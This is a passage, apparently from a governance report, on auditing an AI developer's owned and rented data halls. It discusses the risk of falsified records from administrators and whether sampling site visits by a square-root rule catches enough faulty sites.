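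Automated checks cover only connected systems, and Northmere controls the equipment that produces the feed, so a dishonest administrator could send the auditor false records. Comparing those records with the cloud providers' own makes this harder for the rented halls, but there is no outside source to compare against for the halls Northmere owns.

Northmere's auditor plans ten visits again in the second year, starting with the halls that nobody has yet inspected. Buildings change more slowly than software, which might justify fewer visits in later years. In the years between full audits, the International Accreditation Forum lets certifiers multiply the square root of the number of sites by 0.6, so 20 similar sites would need three visits. If three sites were faulty, those visits would have a 40% chance of finding at least one. That seems too low for a developer that keeps adding data halls.
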